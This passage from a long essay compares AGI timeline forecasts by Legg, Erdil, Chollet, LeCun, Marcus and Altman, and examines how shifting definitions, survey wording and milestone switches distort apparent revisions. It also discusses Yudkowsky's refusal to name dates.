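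Legg's definition of the milestone changed as well. In 2011 he forecast "roughly human level AGI" but called "human level" a rather vague term. In 2023 he wanted AGI judged by a wide set of tests with no gaps in the results. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 he split AGI into levels. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. The summary of the same interview on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) puts full AGI within a decade.

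Whether this made Legg's forecast easier to meet depends on what he meant by "roughly human level" in 2011. If he meant the level of a typical person, minimal AGI is the same milestone with a new name. If he meant the full range of human ability, his date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034, later than the mid-2030 date his old curve gives without any new information about progress. On that reading, progress over those fourteen years was slightly slower than he had expected.

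The typical-person reading is more plausible, partly because minimal AGI is a demanding standard. Under Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass on all the usual human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for a weak point for months and fail to find one. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of the interview, lists visual reasoning and continual learning among the things he thought current systems did badly. When he launched an institute on AGI in September 2026, he said it was premature to claim that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done, and that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg is one of several people who have redefined AGI, and some of the other definitions lower the bar much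 further.

### November 2026

Legg changed his estimate on 25 November 2026, twenty days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He put the chance of AGI before 2028 at over 50%, then at 65%, presumably still meaning minimal AGI.

The 2011 curve gives 15% for the same event. Moving from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 6, and moving to 65% multiplies them by about 10. The questionnaire's numbers leave only about 7%, and moving from there to 65% multiplies the odds by more than 20. These factors reflect everything Legg has learned since 2011, not just one month's news. His odds rose less from September. If he had meant 50% before 2028 all along, they rose by a factor of 1.9. If he had meant 50% by the end of 2028, a curve shaped like his old one would have put roughly 30% before 2028, and the odds rose more than fourfold.

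An update by a factor of 10 is easy to believe over the fifteen years that produced modern AI, but Lifland needed about as large an update between August and November. Legg's position is much easier to defend than Lifland's as a response to evidence, though Legg had the advantage of having always expected AGI at about this time.

### The proto-AGI that came late

In his 2011 post, Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" sooner, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned instead of programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

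By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems that did each of these things separately, but nobody had combined them. The closest match was Gato, which Legg's company DeepMind announced in May 2022. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound, and its conversation was poor.

Legg was forecasting what he would see, which depends partly on how hard people try, so the prediction still missed if, as some readers argue, a determined team could have built such a system in 2019 but nobody was trying very hard. Even if Gato counts in full, it took 10.4 years instead of 8, or 30% longer. Stretching his median for AGI by the same proportion moves it from the end of 2026 to the spring of 2031, about where the non-arrival rule puts it. But one late milestone is weak evidence for such a large correction,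 and the speed of AI progress since 2022 is evidence against it.

His hardware forecast came out similarly. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 reached a little under half of the 10^18 floating-point operations per second he had predicted, and another machine exceeded that speed in 2022.

### Foresight, luck and selection

The AI Futures Project thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have a surprisingly good record, because their old predictions hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. Surveys from the time support the comparison. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists these medians for human-level AI:

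| Survey | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Technology researchers, 2005 | 26 | 2085 |
| Attendees of the AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on AGI's impacts, 2011 | 35 | 2050 |

Even people who attended AGI conferences gave estimates well over a decade later than Legg's. In a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the estimate was still about 2059, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Opinion has since moved much closer to the early dates, and Hassabis moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029 only in October 2026.

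Moravec is a poor example, though, because his forecast looks good today only if one ignores his original date of 2010. Agreement with current opinion also doesn't show that a forecast is right, because AGI has not arrived and current opinion may be wrong too.

The evidence so far slightly favors the later dates. Legg's 2011 curve gave AGI about a 50% chance of not arriving by the end of 2026, while the AGI-09 attendees' answers (10% by 2020, 50% by 2040) imply about 75%, which favors the attendees by 1.5 to 1. If AGI arrives in 2027, Legg will be ahead by about three to one, since his curve gave that year 6.9% and theirs gave it about 2.2%. That would count in his favor but would be far from proof of special insight, because one event can't separate two broad distributions by much, however long ago the forecasters wrote them down.

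Selection weakens the evidence further. If 20 well-known forecasters each picked a date at random between 2000 and 2100, the chance that at least one would land in any given five-year window is 64%, and that person would seem to have forecasting skill. A 1972 survey of 67 researchers in AI and computer science, also on the AI Impacts list, produced a median of 50 years, or 2022. That date looks nearly as good as Legg's today, yet the respondents were choosing from round-number options such as 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

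Three forecasters choosing at random would land in the same window less often, about 7% of the time. But Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg were not independent. Legg took his central premise from Kurzweil's book, and all three relied on the growth of computing power. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2012 analysis by Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, who extrapolated hardware trends and expected human-level AI not much later than the 2030s. Their agreement is better seen as the result of a shared method, with some variation in their estimates of the brain's computing power and the time they allowed for software.

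Carl Shulman, who later influenced Cotra's 2022 revision, raised this objection at the time. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally able people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed very strongly. Legg thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI. He may have been right, but that doesn't answer the objection, because his confidence still depended on whose estimates he chose to count.

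The better argument for these forecasters is their reasoning. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's later date of 2045 for the singularity, arguing that brain science and AI were advancing too slowly. AI then advanced without depending on brain science, by using the growth in computing that Kurzweil and Legg had stressed. They were right about the importance of computing when most experts gave it little weight. This supports their method more than their dates, since Cotra used much the same trend in 2020 and got 2050.

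Nobody could check these dates until now, and a forecaster risks little by naming a year three decades away. Legg gives a 65% chance that minimal AGI will arrive by the start of 2028, thirteen months from now. If it has not arrived by then, the non-arrival rule will apply to him again, though even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to miss a forecast like this about one time in three. Kurzweil's date will then have two years left, and Vinge's range will have three.

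## Researchers who expect later dates: Ege Erdil, François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus

Legg and Kurzweil kept their early dates, while some researchers who named late dates have moved them earlier. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, has brought his median forward by 23 years since 2023, to 2040, which is still more than ten years later than the date Hassabis gives for AGI. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of AI reasoning, has halved his estimate of how long AGI will take to arrive. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are best known for arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, a claim about method that doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

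### Erdil's medians

| Date | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 40 years (2063) | AI that can do any job that could be done remotely |
| 28 March 2025 | about 30 years (2055) | the same |
| 28 March 2025 | about 35 years (2060) | economic growth above 5% a year, several years running |
| 17 April 2025 | around 2045 | AI that does "literally everything" a remote worker can |
| 26 April 2025 | about 20 years (2045) | full automation of remote work |
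| 27 November 2026 | 2040 | full automation |

The March figures come from Erdil and Barnett's podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), and the first April figure comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). Only 20 days separate the two episodes, and no event explains a ten-year move between them. Erdil gave round numbers aloud, after a "maybe", so the written estimate of 26 April is safer to compare with later dates. The 2040 median might also cover physical work, in which case he has moved by more than five years since then.

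Matthew Barnett, an Epoch colleague with shorter timelines, asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way", since his revisions kept going in the same direction. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. He said that before he studied AI, he might have expected 30% annual economic growth to be 200 years away. That was a fair answer in March 2025, but he has since moved his estimates earlier twice more.

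He told listeners of Erdil and Barnett's podcast that revenue had changed his view most. In 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year a decade later. By March 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, so a company reached his range in under three years. He had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, but he gave that less weight because the economy spends very little on mathematicians.

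### The economic case for a long wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) started by extrapolating Nvidia's revenue, which covers chip sales to most AI developers, because no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs that could be done at home, and treated that as the revenue that would go with full automation. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

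He doubted that it would. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He therefore assumed that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling, and wrote that allowing for any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades.

The exact allowance matters more than he suggested. Nvidia was earning a little under $160 billion a year in early 2025, so it needed seven doublings to reach $20 trillion. A first doubling that took about 13 months would fit his steady extrapolation.

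| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 10% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 30% | 28 |
| 50% (growth by a constant amount) | 136 |

A mild slowdown adds only three years. Nvidia's growth was already slowing when Erdil wrote, as he pointed out, but it has since sped up again. Revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. At that pace, annualized revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the same date Erdil got in 2025 by assuming steady growth. This doesn't refute him, because internet revenue growth also slowed only after 1999, but his later date depends on a lasting slowdown, and the one he saw in 2025 didn't last.

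He also expects a shortage of computing power for running AI. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, all Nvidia data center chips at the end of 2024 had the combined computing power of about four million brains. He projected that in 20 years, if it spent $10 trillion a year, the world could run about ten times the computation of all human brains, which he considered a natural point for AI work to overtake human work.

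The comparison overstates how much computation his own milestone requires. He assumes that AI will at first need as much computation as the people now doing remote work, but he then counts everyone alive. If 500 million people hold such jobs and work a quarter of the week (round figures for illustration), AI would need about 30 times the 2024 total, or five doublings, compared with eleven to match every brain.

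His third reason is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist who forecast human-level AI for 2010. Computers do well at many tasks that people find hard and badly at many that people find easy. Erdil explains this by evolution. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computation and software progress combined to go from the level of a middling club chess player to that of a world champion, which suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. Nearly everyone can use a fork or change a plan when something goes wrong, so people are probably close to the best a brain can do at those skills, and machines will have a harder time matching them. In April 2025 he estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents do.

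### What separates Erdil from Kokotajlo

Both men can accept most of this and still disagree about the date, because AI might automate AI research before it can do all other jobs. That could start a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically without more chips or real-world data.

Erdil raised three objections in 2025. He argued that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reading results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also argued that experiments need computing power and data, which extra AI researchers can't supply by thinking harder. Finally, he said that many software improvements work only at large scale, so they may stop coming if computing power stops growing. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance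 that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade while computing power at most doubled.

In a discussion with Kokotajlo published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the figure at 10–20% over the next three years. The old and new estimates are for events that aren't identical, but if each is spread evenly over its period, the old one is about 1% a year and the new one 3.5% to 7%. By that measure, his view of an early explosion has changed far more than his median, which moved from 2045 to 2040.

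Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. He thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as needing too much data to learn, would then disappear quickly. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Both men said a serious plan was needed at either probability. Erdil also expects considerable progress in the coming year. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

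A simplified model shows how disagreement on one premise can put the dates of forecasters who otherwise agree this much more than a decade apart. In it, two forecasters differ only on the chance of an explosion. Both think that if no explosion happens before 2029, the chance that AI has automated all work will rise by an equal amount each year from 2029 to 2060.

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median for full automation |
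|---|---|
| 10% | early 2043 |
| 20% | end of 2040 |
| 30% | early 2038 |
| 40% | spring 2034 |
| 55% | before 2029 |

I chose the slow path so that 20% would reproduce Erdil's 2040.

 

Raising the probability of an explosion from 40% to 55% moves the median more than five years earlier, with all other assumptions unchanged, and the last ten points or so have the largest effect. Evidence about five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 55%. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, both forecasters in the model will give a median of the end of 2044.

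The question is whether automated researchers can keep speeding up without faster growth in computing power and data. METR found a speedup at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if experiments had to share a fixed supply. Erdil said the evidence so far was "not sufficient".

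### Chollet: a missing ability appears

Chollet's reasons have little to do with economics. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy, and memorized text is little help. In 2024 he argued, without giving a date for AGI, that the industry's focus on language models had set it back by five to ten years. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) found this remark circulating again.

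That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, the company's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to problems it had not seen before, which he had said language models couldn't do. He did not call it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

In August 2025, two months before Karpathy settled on a decade, Chollet told Patel that he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five, or about 2030. This is one of the clearer cases of a forecaster responding to evidence, because he had said beforehand which ability models lacked, and a model then showed it.

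Chollet and his colleagues have replaced the benchmark twice since, and models have caught up faster each time. A high score doesn't meet his standard for AGI, though. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### LeCun: the wrong route, but no late date

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to work on systems that learn how the world behaves. In December 2023 he said that existing AI was decades away from common sense. In the autumn of 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer. He could have believed both, because the first statement was about existing systems and the second was about any system.

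In 2024, LeCun estimated that human-level AI would arrive around 2034 or earlier, with a long tail. Erdil's latest published median at that time was 2063, although his objections were mostly economic and he did not reject language models. Someone who thinks the field is on the wrong route but expects researchers to find a new one quickly can therefore expect AGI sooner than someone who thinks the current route is right.

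Surveys about method can cause the same confusion. To support a later date, Voss cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and the mistaken report that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2034. But the survey question didn't cover how long a better approach would take.

### Marcus: claims with a deadline

Marcus has not published a median date for AGI. When the AI 2027 group lengthened its timelines, he wrote that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. Erdil would agree, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2100, so the statement does little to narrow down Marcus's own estimate.

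In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that this wouldn't happen. Musk didn't accept, and Marcus would have won. It was a safe bet, since even Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027 at the time.

His harder test is an open letter to Musk from May 2022, which Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, a livestream by a critic of Marcus, promised to "demolish". Marcus listed five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and said he would concede if it managed three:

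- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

None of these claims can be formally settled before 2029. The one about proofs is the most likely to fail, because AI systems have already translated several long published proofs into computer-checkable form, though Marcus can still argue that his claim covers "any" proof. The words "bug-free" and "reliably" leave similar room for argument in the claims about the code and the novel. The claim about the cook looks safest, since even Erdil's forecast for robots at the end of 2027 includes only simple jobs such as folding laundry.

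## Sam Altman and others: when the definition of AGI moves

Marcus's five claims are specific, yet a word such as "bug-free" still leaves room for argument, and "AGI" leaves far more. Within about two months in the winter of 2025–26, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI might already have gone by, that OpenAI had "basically" built it, and that it felt close. His opinion of OpenAI's models can hardly have changed that much in that time. The remarks are consistent only if AGI means something different in each, and anyone who logged them as forecasts would record revisions that never happened.

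### Altman's statements and what makes each one true

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this requires capable robots, because physical work counts. Erdil estimated that jobs people could do at home pay about $20 trillion a year, while all the world's workers earn very roughly $55–60 trillion. An AI that did every remote job better than people would therefore cover only about a third of work, measured by pay. The definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones.

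Altman began to loosen his definition of AGI in December 2024. Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that Altman guessed AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less". An AI that beat people at most paid work would matter enormously, so he must have had a weaker system in mind. He expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence, which moved the large consequences to superintelligence and allowed an earlier date for AGI.

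A month later he seemed to return to the charter. He wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term, but gave no date (Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). When rumors spread two weeks later that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he dismissed them as hype (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). The two statements are consistent, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it.

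In August 2025 Altman said in a television interview that AGI was "not a super useful term". The next month he gave the German newspaper Die Welt a forecast that didn't use the term, saying he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). Pocket calculators already do things people cannot, so the forecast depends on what counts as "extraordinarily capable". He also said OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was, but accepted that AI might still fail at things people find easy. By that account, AGI had arrived if the test was knowledge, but not if the test allowed no gaps, as with the one Legg proposed for minimal AGI.

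That December, Altman told the Big Technology podcast that AGI might already have passed by, according to Windows Central, which complained that technology executives redefine the term each time they use it. His remark is true if AGI means a machine that talks fluently about almost anything, as many people would have imagined it in 2015. Early in 2026 he told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, as *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The correction fits the charter's definition of AGI, as does his comment in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", which Tech Newsday reported in *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

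Altman's claims that summer came in an odd order. In June he still expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By late July he thought the singularity had already arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also reported an expert's objection that the Hugging Face breach didn't prove it. The singularity in Vinge's sense requires superhuman intelligence, which goes well beyond AGI. Yet when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the smaller claim, about AGI, and hedged it more heavily.

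*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

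His best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzle benchmark that Chollet started. Astra scored 99.9% on it and used about half as many actions per level as people did. On the test's neutral setup, which excludes software OpenAI designed for its model, Astra scored 62.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. The charter's definition is even further from being met. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

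In his latest statement, on stage at an Amazon conference in December 2026, Altman gave no date for AGI. He predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing "humanity knows of in the universe", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The one date he has repeated is 2030, but for models that outdo people, not for AGI by name. His underlying forecast may have been fairly steady the whole time.

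### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the definition also had financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its license to OpenAI's technology covered only pre-AGI systems, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

| Stage | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
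| 2019 agreement | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board |
| Reports around the start of 2025 | A system capable of generating $100 billion in profits | Largely the accounts |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI's declaration, if outsiders confirmed it | An independent panel of experts |
| September 2026, according to Brockman | No contractual meaning | Nobody |

The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* mentions reports about Microsoft's own standard for AGI, which is where the $100 billion figure comes from. At the time OpenAI wasn't making a profit, and Altman said it lost money even on its $200-a-month subscriptions. The Verge had heard that OpenAI planned to combine its models into a single "AGI" product, perhaps to reach the threshold sooner.

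Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure what an AI can do. Apple earns about $100 billion a year, largely by selling phones. An AI could replace most office workers and still earn its maker very little if rivals sold equally good systems. A forecaster could truthfully have predicted AGI by Microsoft's definition in the 2030s and by the charter's in 2028, or the other way round, depending on how much competition they expected.

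The 2025 agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, past any declaration of AGI, so the date of a declaration mattered less. OpenAI could use the word freely once the trigger was gone. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. A commercial motive explains the timing of the claim better than any test result does, but it doesn't make the claim false.

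### What a change of wording is worth in years

In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that within five years AI would pass any test that people take, but that AGI might be much further away if it were defined another way. Surveys by AI Impacts can be used to estimate how much further.

AI Impacts asked some machine learning researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The median answers to the two questions were far apart both times AI Impacts asked.

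| Wording | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| All occupations | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| Gap between the wordings | 104 years | 69 years | |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the gap can't come from one group knowing more. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them picture the hardest parts of the work.

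In the year between the surveys, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to the first question moved 13 years earlier. The difference in wording between the two questions changed the median by more than five times as much. If a journalist had compared the first question's median from 2022 with the second question's from 2023, expert opinion would have appeared to move 56 years later, even though the medians for both questions had moved earlier.

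In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a stricter question, defining AGI as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050.

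The condition makes that date earlier. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). If the later half of the conditional forecast were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, that year would be about 2062. The figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

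The demanding wording still doesn't explain why the panel's date is so late. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must match the best experts, is at least as hard to reach as the panel's definition in most respects. Lifland's median for it that same spring was about mid-2033, some 17 years before the panel's conditional date. So most of that gap must be a real disagreement about AI.

### One forecaster, three milestones

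Lifland and Kokotajlo each forecast more than one milestone, so the effect of switching milestones can be measured within one person's views. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues updated both men's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and for the Automated Coder. A reader who remembers January 2035 as "Lifland's AGI date" and then sees an April headline about the Automated Coder could mistake the difference between milestones for a change in his forecast.

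| | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, April 2026 | about mid-2033 | about mid-2029 |
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| Apparent revision | 4.5 years earlier | 2.5 years earlier |
| Change of belief | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Change of milestone | 3 years | 1 year |

Switching milestones accounts for two thirds of Lifland's apparent revision but two fifths of Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo expects AI to get from one milestone to the other faster. Lifland therefore seems to have revised his estimate much more than Kokotajlo, although they moved by the same amount once the switch is excluded.

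Switching milestones can also hide a revision. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. His median for the next stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, was about the end of 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Headlines would have given 2027 in both months, even though his forecast for the later stage had moved earlier by at least a year.

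Forecasts are safer to compare when they share either a milestone or a date, because even those from the same winter can conflict. On 30 December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project lists his January median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as December 2030. Together, these dates imply that AI will match the top experts at virtually everything before it can match the best AI researchers. He had probably shortened his estimates slightly between the two posts, since by April the group gave his old Automated Coder median as late 2029.

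The choice of definition matters more as the forecast dates get closer, because a one-year gap between definitions becomes a larger share of the wait. Measured from mid-August 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast put an Automated Coder 15 months away and a Superhuman AI Researcher about 28 months away, nearly twice as far off. When Cotra lowered her bar in 2022, her median was still almost two decades away, so a reader could treat the lower bar as a detail.

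### Whether to stop using the word

The case for dropping the term "AGI" is strong. Bengio calls the idea of an AI reaching human level "meaningless", and Altman doubted that the term was useful, though he later used it. Informed people now place AGI anywhere from 2025 to after 2050, and listeners can't tell from the term alone how much of that range reflects disagreement about AI rather than about the definition. Companies also risk little by claiming to have reached AGI, because nobody can check the claim.

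The usual response to a shifting definition of AGI is to name the specific event being forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, distinguishes the time until an AI has particular abilities, changes the physical world, or has taken over AI research from the time until people can no longer change the outcome, AI is visibly in charge, or everyone is dead. Forecasts of these events can differ by years without contradicting each other.

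Named milestones, which the table above relies on, solve much of the problem, but they can change too. The AI Futures Project replaced its Superhuman Coder milestone with an easier one, Automated Coder, within nine months. Its November post describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The first description is easier to meet, because an AI could run an accounts department without being the best accountant alive. The tests are also hypothetical, since no company is likely to try working without its engineers and then without AI to check whether it has an Automated Coder.

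A measured quantity would remove that kind of doubt. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary that safety requirements be tied to capability thresholds based mainly on "perplexity". In standard usage, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its progress.

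Anyone could name the exact day a model crossed a perplexity threshold. But forecasters can't tell from a perplexity score which jobs the model can do, so they have to guess which score corresponds to an AI that can replace a researcher. The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty with METR's time horizons.

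## Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, and the case for publishing probabilities

Almost everyone discussed so far has named a year, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that AI could kill everyone, now declines to. He once did, and has recalled going to a science fiction convention in a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005".

### Why he won't name a year

Yudkowsky's main argument, set out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is that almost nobody can time a new technology more than a year or two ahead. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because a researcher who can't yet see how to do something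 feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. He also argues that the date depends on the people who know the most, while everyone else judges it by how hard the problem seems to them.

Two famous surprises show that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not how often. Yudkowsky's other evidence is an exchange with a conference panel that had mostly agreed AGI was far off. He asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that the panelists had not based their distant dates on any model of AI progress.

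The fire alarm of the title comes from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. A student alone reported it 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, because every sign would be open to dispute until the end. Disagreement has lasted, as he predicted. He also expected that calling AGI ten years away would become respectable only very late, if at all. Hinton was saying "5 to 20 years" in 2023, but it is still unknown whether that was very late.

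In his December 2021 essay against Cotra's method, Yudkowsky added more personal reasons for not giving dates. He called naming particular years cognitively harmful and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also thought timelines were bad for people's mental health, and he worried that a long, careful report full of caveats would give its number more authority than it deserved.

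He also thinks dates distract from the argument about danger. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reports asking Yudkowsky why he feared AI more than other disasters. Yudkowsky replied with a numbered list of claims and asked which ones Caplan denied. The first was that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal. In the December 2025 LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he complained of people trading "their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs".

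Yudkowsky's strongest point, about the two-year horizon, counts heavily against Cotra's 2020 median, which was thirty years away. It counts much less against the forecasts of November 2026. Those dates were about a year away, and the forecasts relied on METR's access to unreleased models at a leading company, the kind of inside knowledge he thought a forecaster needed.

### The dates he has implied

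Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who makes plans is acting on some probability distribution, whether or not they write it down. In the 2021 essay he conceded that his own behavior seemed to imply a median well before 2050. He also forecast that if developers reach AGI with methods as inefficient as today's, they will probably do so before about 2040 (he put three question marks after the year), because someone would have found a better method by then.

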